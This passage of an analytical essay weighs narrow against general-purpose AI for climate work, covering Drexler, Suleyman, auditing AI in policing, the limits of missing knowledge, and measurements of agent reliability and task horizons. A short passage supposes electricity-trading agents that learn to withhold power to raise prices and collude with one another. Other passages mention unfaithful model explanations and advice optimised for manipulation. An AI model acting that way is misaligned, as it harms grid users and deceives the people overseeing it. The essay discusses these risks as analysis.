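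His example is a perfect translator, which might need to know history, chemistry and psychology. Its job still ends once it has translated the text, so it does not need to plan beyond that. A flood service could likewise use everything known about rivers without having a goal for what happens to them.

Drexler would permit more than Aguirre, including superintelligent design and planning services, as long as people judge the results. He distinguishes advice optimised to be good from advice optimised to be accepted, because optimising for acceptance rewards manipulation. He also separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Companies and armies have reasons to hand tactical control to AI when speed matters, despite the risks. Developing a national energy strategy takes months, and people can evaluate advice about it, so there is much less reason to hand that decision to AI.

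He concedes that this arrangement carries "ample risks". AI services could help criminals, or help someone build the dangerous agent that the arrangement was meant to make unnecessary. He also calls for more research on when a system of services might start to behave like an agent.

#### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to keep the word "superintelligence" but restrict what it covers. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. In a commentary on interest.co.nz, he says the aim is to avoid an unbounded entity with total autonomy. He argues that people would forever have to contain a system that keeps improving itself, and says he has met nobody who can explain how to guarantee that.

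Suleyman would permit an AI companion for everyone, medical superintelligence and a large energy programme. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, and expects AI to help with lighter batteries, carbon removal and fusion. He shares much of Schmidt's optimism about the climate but rejects unlimited systems. His best evidence is that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the difficult cases that a medical journal sets for its readers, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. But a companion that helps with learning, work and daily life covers many domains, and the phrase "tend towards" sets no firm limit.

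Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the proposal. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the plan as a sign that the company intends to catch up in the race to AGI. Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reports that Microsoft has promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability. That promise will put Microsoft at a disadvantage if its rivals don't make it too, and Suleyman says that less safe systems may develop faster.

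### Whether anyone can check the work

Relins and Birks are more concerned with whether people can check how well an AI system works than with how well it works. They write about British policing, where narrow AI tools match faces or estimate whether someone will reoffend, but the argument applies to any public service accountable for its mistakes. Under official guidance, a system should be accurate, fair between groups and explainable, and a person should be responsible for it. They argue that people can check all four requirements in a narrow system but can't adequately check any of them in a general-purpose model.

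The simplest argument for bounded tasks is that accuracy is easier to measure. Developers can count the errors of a face matcher or a weather model, but not the errors in a language model's analysis of a case. Police forces can also learn from each other's results with a face matcher, because they all use it for the same task, while evidence from one use of a language model is little help in judging the next. Even an automatic check can mislead. Relins and Birks cite work by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. That finding counts against the overnight programming that impressed Schmidt, which relied on a test to score each attempt.

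Bias in a narrow system shows up as a difference in error rates. If a face matcher fails more often on one ethnic group, analysts can measure the gap, look for missing training data and try to correct it. A language model can also show bias in its wording, such as by calling one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". Noticing this requires close reading, which may be impractical for thousands of reports, and a new version of the model may behave differently. Relins and Birks also cite a study by Bai and colleagues in which models passed direct tests for prejudice but still linked race with crime and weapons in indirect tests.

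Engineers can explain a narrow model's output by varying the inputs and seeing which ones change the result. With a flood model, they could find out whether a high forecast came from the rainfall or from a faulty river gauge. A language model will explain its answer if asked, but Turpin and colleagues found that such explanations often don't reflect what produced the answer, so the user has to check the explanation as well. Methods for looking inside large models are still experimental, and an organisation that rents a commercial model usually can't look inside it at all.

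Accountability depends on who does the thinking. When a narrow tool gives a police officer a risk score, the officer weighs it against information the tool lacks and makes the decision. When a language model writes the whole analysis, it does the officer's share of the reasoning too. The officer can then find a mistake only by redoing the analysis, which takes the time the model was supposed to save. Good prose makes mistakes even harder to find. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

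Some of this criticism is unfair, because much of the difficulty comes from the task. A climate plan written by a civil servant has no error rate either, and a minister can't directly observe the civil servant's reasoning. But the minister can question the civil servant, who has a track record and a job to lose.

Relins and Birks propose that an organisation should choose a narrow tool if one can do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. Otherwise, they say, it should write down why it can't use one, so that it adopts a general-purpose model out of need and not convenience.

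Advocates of narrow tools admit that often none will be available, because the training data doesn't exist, the task is too new or development costs too much. They also point out that narrow systems have a poor record in parts of criminal justice, so being able to check a tool doesn't make it fair. Narrow tools are manageable partly because they are slow and expensive to build, which keeps their number low enough for auditors to keep up. That slowness and expense are also a drawback for a city that needs flood warnings before next winter.

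For policing, they go further and recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and findings for particular police tasks. An independent regulator would decide when that condition had been met. A full pause is harder to justify for a council that uses a chatbot to answer questions about solar grants, because the council has no power to arrest people. Still, the stakes depend on how an output is used, and they are high even for a routine summary if a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection.

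### Three systems to compare

The three reasons don't necessarily support using the same AI systems, although they sound as if they do. The table shows how they apply to a flood forecaster, a language model that drafts climate policy and an agent that trades electricity. The trading agent appears twice because the results depend on how its developers build it.

| System | On performance | On safety | On assurance |
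|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow flood forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that drafts climate policy | Doubtful | Yes, with care | Not yet |
| Narrow agent that trades electricity | Yes | Mostly yes | Partly |
| General-purpose agent that trades electricity | Doubtful | Less acceptable as it improves | Not yet |

Everyone accepts the flood-forecasting system as long as it only forecasts. It uses little computing power and has no goals, and people can compare its predictions with the river's actual levels. But its error rate mostly reflects its performance on ordinary floods, because extreme ones are rare. Marcus's complaint about rare situations with little data therefore also applies to the kind of system he would like to fund.

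The groups would disagree about the policy drafter. Marcus would doubt that it could reason well about something no country has done before. The safety proposals could allow it, because it produces a document and people decide what to do with it. Aguirre could count it as Tool AI, and Drexler would accept it as a planning service if its developers hadn't optimised it to persuade people. But it fails all of Relins and Birks's checks, because it produces long, persuasive text on a question with no agreed right answer, and there is no narrow tool to use instead. A government could buy the system this year if it followed Aguirre, but would wait if it applied Relins and Birks's reasoning to climate policy.

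The trading agent raises a different problem because nobody approves each trade. It would charge a large battery when power is cheap and sell the power when it is expensive. A narrow version could learn from plenty of price data and be scored clearly by its profit. Keep The Future Human names an "auction bidding bot" among the least problematic kinds of AI, because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. Drexler's category of tactical decisions includes this sort of trading. Suleyman might be less comfortable, since he wants real restrictions on autonomy. Relins and Birks could measure the agent's errors, but they would normally look to hold responsible a person who decides whether to act on the output, and here there is no such person.

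Profit is also the wrong thing to measure if the public wants a reliable grid. The agent might learn that holding back power on a tight evening raises the price. Several such agents might learn to do this together, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even narrow AIs could collude. The main worry in the Live Science piece is this type of system, an incomplete intelligence with a narrow objective, freedom to act and access to critical infrastructure. Building the agent for a single task does little to prevent withholding or collusion. A limit on how much power it may withhold, with a regulator watching the bids, would probably do more.

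Now suppose the company replaces the narrow agent with a language model that reads the news, studies the weather and places the same bids. The deployment is still bounded, but Relins and Birks would class it as general-purpose because of the underlying model, and Aguirre would worry more with every upgrade. The battery's owner would judge the agents by profit, so if the general-purpose one earned more, anyone who wanted to keep the narrow one would have to persuade a regulator to ban its replacement.

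## Is missing knowledge what holds climate action back?

The choice between general and special-purpose AI matters for the climate only if people lack something that AI can supply. Friedman and Dotson think people already know what to do about climate change and have failed to do it, so a better source of answers won't help much.

### The case that people know enough already

Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, makes the argument as a conversation set in 2035. The builders of a superintelligence ask it how humanity can live longer and more prosperous lives, and it tells them to get the world economy off fossil fuels. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the roadmap since the early 2020s and that following it takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year. It adds that the job is harder now because they burned more fossil fuel to power its data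 centres, borrowed recklessly to build them and let another decade go by.

Dotson writes that there are plenty of technical reports, but changing policy means building coalitions, winning public support and overcoming the companies that profit from the present system. A language model can summarise the reports, but he fears that politicians would then hide behind its apparent authority while dismissing people's objections.

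In *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, an article for Physics World, Hansson sees "definitely no need for AI" in solving the climate crisis, because people have known all the solutions for decades. He lists phasing out fossil fuels, reversing deforestation, using less energy and fewer resources, regulating global trade, and ending the economy's dependence on growth. He blames short-term profiteering, and he thinks AI makes it worse.

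Governments' own promises are better evidence than these opinions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects emissions under both current and announced policies. Révolution Énergétique's *Le monde ne se décarbone pas assez vite* (2026) reports that emissions stay at about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year until 2050 under current policies, but fall to 30 billion under announced ones. Closing that gap of eight billion tonnes mostly requires governments to do what they said they would. According to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), closing the gap would lower warming in 2100 from about 2.9°C to about 2.5°C.

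But keeping every promise still leaves 30 billion tonnes a year, and Hansson's list doesn't explain how to eliminate them. "Phasing out fossil fuels" is a goal, and a steelmaker who fully agrees with it still needs a way to make steel without coal at a price somebody will pay.

### How much of the technology exists

In the 2023 update of its roadmap to net zero, the IEA estimated that technologies already available could deliver more than 80% of the emissions cuts needed by 2030, but that about 35% of the cuts in 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. Energy-related emissions were 37 billion tonnes in 2022, so 35% is very roughly 13 billion tonnes a year. Dotson's claim that "we already have the technology" is therefore right about this decade but too strong for the full path to net zero.

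The share has fallen from nearly half in the 2021 edition, though, partly because companies began to sell sodium-ion batteries and test a new kind of hydrogen equipment at full scale over the next two years. Neither step required anyone to discover a new principle. "Not on the market" often means that a prototype works but nobody has built the full-size plant, so the 35% overstates how much basic knowledge is missing. It also understates how much people can do with existing technology, because a cut made early keeps saving emissions every year until 2050.

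The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that about 115 of the 640 energy technologies the agency tracks are on sale but hardly used. Almost 80 of those reached the market more than five years ago. Since 2020, about 40% of the nearly 400 designs then in development have moved up at least one stage, but only 20% of the technologies already on sale in 2020 have moved any further. So technologies seem to be moving through development faster than buyers are adopting them.

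This is good evidence for Friedman's side, but it doesn't prove that the will to act is missing. A count of technologies gives a minor component the same weight as a solar panel. The IEA also accepts that some products should fail because something better comes along. If a low-carbon product goes unsold because it costs twice as much as the ordinary one, either a government subsidy or an engineer's cheaper design could fix that.

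### Electricity compared with cement and steel

In electricity, the obstacles are mostly to building things. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies and other organisations that support net zero, calls the transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge" in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026). Solar panels, batteries and electric cars are spreading because they increasingly make more economic sense than fossil fuels, and the commission expects electric cars to make up more than a quarter of new car sales this year. China installs as much renewable power as the rest of the world combined, and about ten times as much as India. Indian developers can buy much the same panels, so the difference must arise mainly after the technology has been invented.

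Waiting for permits is part of what holds climate action back. The IEA calculated that the world would need to add about two million kilometres of power lines each year to 2030, but building grid infrastructure can take more than a decade, and permits are a particularly slow step. Regulators can cause delay even when they are doing their job. Their rules, meant to avoid any risk of a blackout, keep grid companies using older equipment when proven, more flexible equipment is on sale.

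Finance is another obstacle. World investment in clean energy was about $1.8 trillion in 2023 and would have to reach about $4.5 trillion a year by the early 2030s. In developing countries other than China, it would have to grow sevenfold. A solar farm needs no fuel, so nearly all of its cost comes at the start. Countries where loans are expensive therefore pay much more for the same electricity.

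Methane leaks are perhaps the best example for people who blame slow climate action on a lack of will. Methane is a strong greenhouse gas, and oil and gas companies could cut their emissions of it by 75% by spending about $75 billion in total by 2030. That is 2% of the industry's net income in 2022, and the companies could earn some of it back by selling the gas they captured. Even a superintelligent AI would not make these cuts much more affordable.

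Cement and steel are different. Clean electricity doesn't deal with the carbon dioxide that limestone releases when heated, so cement makers have to change the recipe or capture the gas. One new recipe replaces some of the kiln-fired limestone with heated clay. It is on a World Economic Forum list of promising technologies, described in WAM's *A new WEF report highlights technologies* (2026). The IEA calls the history of carbon capture largely one of "underperformance".

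These industries also spend less on research. The share of revenue that cement and steel companies spend on it is 20% to 70% below the share in carmaking and renewable energy, according to the IEA's *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty*. Aviation and shipping companies have reduced their share over the past decade. AI also competes with energy for venture capital. Energize's *Batteries lead global energy patent surge, says IEA* reports that AI took almost 30% of the world's total in 2025, while energy's share fell.

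Cheap research could do real good, but it wouldn't be enough. Clean steel costs more than ordinary steel and works no better, so a mill needs customers who will pay extra or a carbon price that raises its rivals' costs. The IEA found that several of the first large projects for near-zero steel and for removing carbon dioxide from the air needed emergency funding or cut jobs because costs rose and future policy was uncertain.

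Carbon removal depends on invention more than anything else on the list, but how much of it the world needs depends on how much countries are willing to do now. If they don't do more by 2030, the IEA's roadmap relies on removing nearly five billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the second half of the century to get back to 1.5°C, with methods that are expensive and unproven at that scale. Each year of delay therefore leaves more of the problem to methods that still have to be developed.

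### How much would more intelligence help?

Amodei, whose company builds some of the most capable models, has a useful way to think about this. In economics, the marginal return to something is the extra output from adding a bit more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and asks what would still hold them back. He names five things, and each has a counterpart in climate work:

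- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and materials age at their own pace. Cement for a bridge needs long tests, however quickly somebody designed it.
- **Missing data.** An engineer can't work out how much carbon dioxide a rock formation will hold without drilling into it.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow quickly, so even a superb forecaster of the weather could see only a little further ahead.
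- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments limit what anyone can do. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, although it works.
- **Physical laws.** Limestone contains carbon, and no amount of intelligence changes that.

Some arithmetic shows how much these limits matter. Suppose a transmission line takes 12 years, of which two go on design and ten on permits, land and construction. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the line takes 10.2 years. If AI makes it infinitely faster, the line still takes ten. Now suppose a new battery material takes ten years, of which six go on working out what to try and four on making and testing it. The same tenfold speed-up brings it down to 4.6 years. These numbers are invented, but the rule behind them is a standard one in computing called Amdahl's Law:

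overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. The whole project goes about 1.2 times faster for the line, where p is one sixth, and about 2.2 times faster for the battery, where p is 0.6.

The formula assumes that the steps stay the same, and Amodei doesn't think they will. He expects AI to be heavily constrained at first and then to get around many of the constraints, though never physical laws. For example, an AI system might design a cable that carries twice the power on existing towers, so nobody would need a permit for a new route. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this is too cautious, and doubts anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck has no way around it. That doubt is reasonable, but a government can't base its plan for 2035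 on a solution nobody has found yet, and emissions accumulate while it waits for one.

### Why inventions take so long to matter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects on the economy to take decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but gradually. It divides technological change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, adoption is the decision to use one, and diffusion is the slower process in which the technology spreads through the economy and everything around it adapts.

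Each stage has its own limits on its speed, according to slides by Narayanan. Self-driving cars took decades because existing data wasn't enough, and developers had to learn from cars on real roads. To illustrate diffusion, he describes factory owners who gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came after they switched to many small motors, which meant new layouts, jobs and habits.

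Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that even an advanced AI couldn't remove many of these limits by improving itself, because they lie outside the AI system. For example, a climate project would still have to wait for its planning inquiry.

AI and clean technology go through similar stages before they are widely used, so an AI-designed battery has to get through them twice. Research laboratories first have to learn to use the AI well. Carmakers then have to test the battery, build factories for it and persuade people to buy the cars. Better AI makes only the laboratories' part much easier.

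The speed of diffusion can change, however. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel through which about 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass, caused what the IEA regards as the largest energy supply shock in history. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that sales of electric cars then surged in some of the affected countries. The cars were already on sale, but people had become more eager to stop depending on imported oil.

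Both sides of this argument cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Dotson uses it, along with the Apollo programme and the repair of the ozone layer, to show how fast governments can move once they commit. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses it to show that thinking is only a small part of such an effort. His October 2026 column in The Korea Times, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, took 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80%.

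Cost is a poor measure of importance. Without the 4%, the other plants would have been useless. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, told Congress that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." The comparison mostly shows that a second Los Alamos would have added little without more uranium. Dotson's use of it also has a weakness, because the army was the only customer, wanted a handful of bombs and hardly cared what they cost, whereas clean steel has to win over thousands of buyers who care a great deal about cost. Protecting the ozone layer is a closer parallel to climate action because countries had to cooperate, but they only had to give up a small group of chemicals.

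### Can invention make up for missing will?

The best reply to Friedman is that people's will to act depends partly on price. Voters who reject a policy that doubles their electricity bill may accept one that lowers it. Amodei concedes that technology isn't the only limit on climate progress, but he expects AI-assisted research to make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many of the objections become "moot". On this view, Friedman has cause and effect reversed, and people lack the will because the technology isn't yet good enough.

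Solar power strongly supports this reply. Wind and solar together grew from a negligible share of the world's electricity in 2000 to nearly 15% in 2024, according to Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). If governments carry out the policies they have announced, the IEA expects solar panels to produce more power than coal plants by 2035. The Energy Transitions Commission thinks that hostile federal policy in the United States has kept the transition there from accelerating but hasn't stopped it. India reached its target of 50% non-fossil generating capacity five years early, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA warns of lasting Hormuz shock* (2026). Clean power spread because it became a better buy, not because these countries all developed a stronger conscience at the same time.

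But much of the fall in price came after the invention, and governments helped to pay for it. According to the IEA's history of the lithium-ion battery, public money funded the early research, often in public laboratories. Governments then made it clear that they wanted electric cars on the road, and private companies improved the battery for that market. Factories grew, costs fell, and sales of the cheaper batteries grew. In general, costs fall fastest after a technology goes on sale, because manufacturers learn by making it. Even an excellent battery designed by an AI system would therefore be expensive at first. Someone would still have to buy enough of them for manufacturers to bring the cost down, and governments may have to do so for a long time.

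So political will and invention have each helped to produce the other. When a country supports a technology early, while it is still expensive, every later government finds it easier to do the same. This helps Amodei's case, since AI could give governments better technologies to support. It helps much less with arguments like Schmidt's, that we should bet on AI because governments have failed.

Cheap clean technology also does little by itself to close existing fossil fuel plants. Once a company has built a coal plant, the plant makes money whenever the price of power covers its fuel and running costs. New solar has to compete with those costs alone, because the coal plant's construction is already paid for. Révolution Énergétique points out that in the IEA's projections under current and announced policies, renewables grow only enough to cover the rise in world energy demand. Coal may also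 last longer in parts of Asia, where governments worried about imported oil and gas may prefer to burn domestic coal. The growth of solar and other renewables still depends on politics. In 2025, the IEA cut its forecast of renewables in 2030 by 5% after changes in policy and regulation.

Amodei argues that people usually adopt a new technology eventually if each person can choose it for themselves, while the technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective decision. An electric car is a personal choice, but a power line across three counties or a store of carbon dioxide under a town needs a collective decision. AI could therefore do most to make up for missing political will by inventing technologies that people can adopt individually.

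### Problems where knowledge is scarcer

Amodei's strongest case is disease. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that a shortage of talent limits how often they happen. His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. He thinks that if AI made such discoveries ten times as often, medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

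Mukunda doubts it, because AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and programming, while an experiment on a cancer patient can take years to produce a result. Better judgement may reduce the number of failed experiments, but each experiment still takes just as long. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

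Amodei replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with a tenth of the effect needs about a hundred times as many patients to give an equally clear result. A drug that works very well needs a much smaller trial, and regulators approve it sooner. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Better ideas can therefore shorten some trials as well as the research before them, though testing a treatment meant to prevent dementia 20 years later would still be slow.

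The other difference from climate is that medicine, as Amodei points out, has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used. Still, it would be wrong to assume that every disease persists because we lack knowledge and every climate problem because we lack the will to act.

| Problem | What is scarcest | What better AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | An understanding of the cause | A lot, though trials would still take years |
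| Malaria | Repeated treatment in poor regions | A one-dose vaccine that is easier to deliver |
| Clean electricity | Permits, power lines and cheap loans | Some savings, and ways to need fewer permits |
| Low-carbon cement and steel | Cheap methods, and buyers who will pay extra | Better methods, but not the buyers |
| A carbon tax | Agreement on who pays | Better estimates of who would pay what |

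Malaria is more like electricity than Alzheimer's. Doctors can treat it, but people catch it again and need treatment each time, so the hard part is reaching them repeatedly. A vaccine that worked after one dose would require far less organisation, just as cheap solar panels make it easier to cut emissions without a treaty.

Better knowledge would help least with a carbon tax. An AI system could estimate what the tax would cost every household in the country, and it might find a version that leaves most of them better off. But the households that lose money and the people who don't believe the estimate could still vote against it.

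## Why a capable system may still be unreliable on long, open-ended work

Finding a cheaper way to make low-carbon cement takes months of connected steps, and an AI system can be good at every step and still fail at the whole project. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and any mistake ruins the project, it will finish a 10-step project about 90% of the time but a 100-step project only about 37% of the time. A real agent's success rate depends on how often it makes mistakes, whether it notices them, and how much damage they do before then. An average test score gives little information about any of these.

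### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more capable agents are also more reliable, using a definition of reliability from aviation and nuclear safety. The version of their paper published at a 2026 machine learning conference covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where an agent talks to a customer and then changes bookings or issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

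Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

The first group is consistency, which includes whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it attempts a task. For each task, the score is:

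outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The team averages these scores over all the tasks. Their first preprint had a mistake in this formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

Robustness is the ratio of an agent's success rate under changed conditions to its normal success rate. If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally but 60% when somebody rewords the instructions, it scores 60/80, or 0.75, for robustness to wording. Similar ratios measure robustness to broken tools and changed data formats.

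Predictability is about whether an agent's stated confidence is any guide to its success. The main metric is based on the Brier score, which forecasters also use:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The agent's loss on a task is (c − y)², where c is its confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that was 90% sure loses 0.01 if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. A separate metric, discrimination, measures how often the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A grid operator who only has time to check the doubtful outputs needs an agent that discriminates well.

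Safety combines how often an agent breaks the rules with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

*GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of the Princeton team's online results, shows why the team keeps the safety score out of its overall average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety even though it broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, or about one conversation in sixteen. The violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. A language model judged the violations, so the figures contain some errors.

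On the same page, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. With five attempts at each of 26 tasks, that means the outcome varied between attempts on roughly five to seven tasks. Its discrimination is 0.72, so its confidence is a weak guide to which outputs to check.

### What the reliability scores show

The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists all 15 agents, and four of them give an idea of the range:

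| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Least consistent in outcome | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Agents became moderately more reliable on τ-bench, where they choose from a fixed set of actions, but barely more reliable on GAIA, where they have to work out how to navigate the web. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Agents handle broken tools well, but some do worse when the same request is reworded. Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because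 they can attempt a task in more ways.

Two features of the metrics complicate this conclusion. The least accurate agent has better outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen, because an agent that nearly always fails is very consistent. This makes weak models look more reliable than they are in practice and hides some of the progress made since. The predictability score, by contrast, can overstate progress. An agent that always reports complete certainty gets a score equal to its accuracy, so its score rises just because it succeeds more often. This metric therefore isn't entirely independent of accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics that way.

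The results also cover only two sets of tasks, with one way of running the agents on each. They don't include Claude Opus 4.8 or any later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. So they show that reliability can lag behind capability, but not how large the gap is now.

A small gap may also matter. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish tools that help a person from agents that replace one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be very useful if a person checks its output, but it may be unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately, especially when nobody can predict which 10% of its attempts will fail.

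### How long a task can an agent complete?

GAIA and τ-bench tasks are short compared with a research project. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how well agents do as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the agent's success rate falls as the time people need rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it would succeed half the time according to the curve. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times out of five.

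A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, and an agent usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that the professionals were new to each task, so two hours is the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. An engineer who had worked on the same system for years might need much less.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks in its original set took people between one second and 16 hours, so they were of little use for distinguishing a model that could manage 20-hour tasks from one that could manage 60-hour tasks.

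Even the shorter estimates have wide margins of error. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January using a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and METR said that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins.

Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

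Horizons differ much more outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in fields such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, but the horizons themselves had very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 16-hour horizon in programming could therefore have a horizon of minutes, or of weeks, in planning a power grid.

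### From half the time to nearly always

Few people would let an agent run part of a power grid if it failed half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. A mathematical model can estimate it instead if the model's assumptions hold.

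The simplest one is in Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Call the chance of getting through one minute q. The chance of getting through t minutes is q multiplied by itself t times, or qᵗ. If T is the 50% horizon, then q to the power T must equal one half, so q = 2^(−1/T). Substituting this into qᵗ gives:

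chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

The formula for an agent's chance of completing a task is the same as the one for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time) as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

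To find the longest task an agent can do at some required success rate p, rearrange the formula:

t = T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

Suppose an agent can do two days of a programmer's work half the time, so that T = 16 hours. On this model, it would meet an 80% standard only on tasks of up to about 5.2 hours (0.322 × 16 hours), and a 99% standard only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes (0.0145 × 16 hours).

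Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote in February 2026 that the failure rate probably isn't constant after all. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with an extra number, k, that lets the rate change during the task:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

If k is 1, this is the old formula. If k is below 1, the longer the agent keeps going, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows my own calculations of how this changes a 16-hour horizon.

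| Failure rate | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Falling, as for AI agents (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 20% |
| Falling faster, as for people (k = 0.37) | 45 minutes | Under a second | 31% |

The new formula predicts higher success rates for agents on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. It also implies that people can do no more than a second of work at 99% reliability, which is obviously false, so these curves are unreliable far from the data. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's but puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

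The 80% horizon is a safer figure to rely on because METR measures it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 15 minutes, about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate predicts about a third, and k = 0.6 predicts about 15%, so the measured ratio lies between the two. A strong result at 50% also doesn't guarantee a strong one at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, and Ord couldn't explain why.

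### What checking changes

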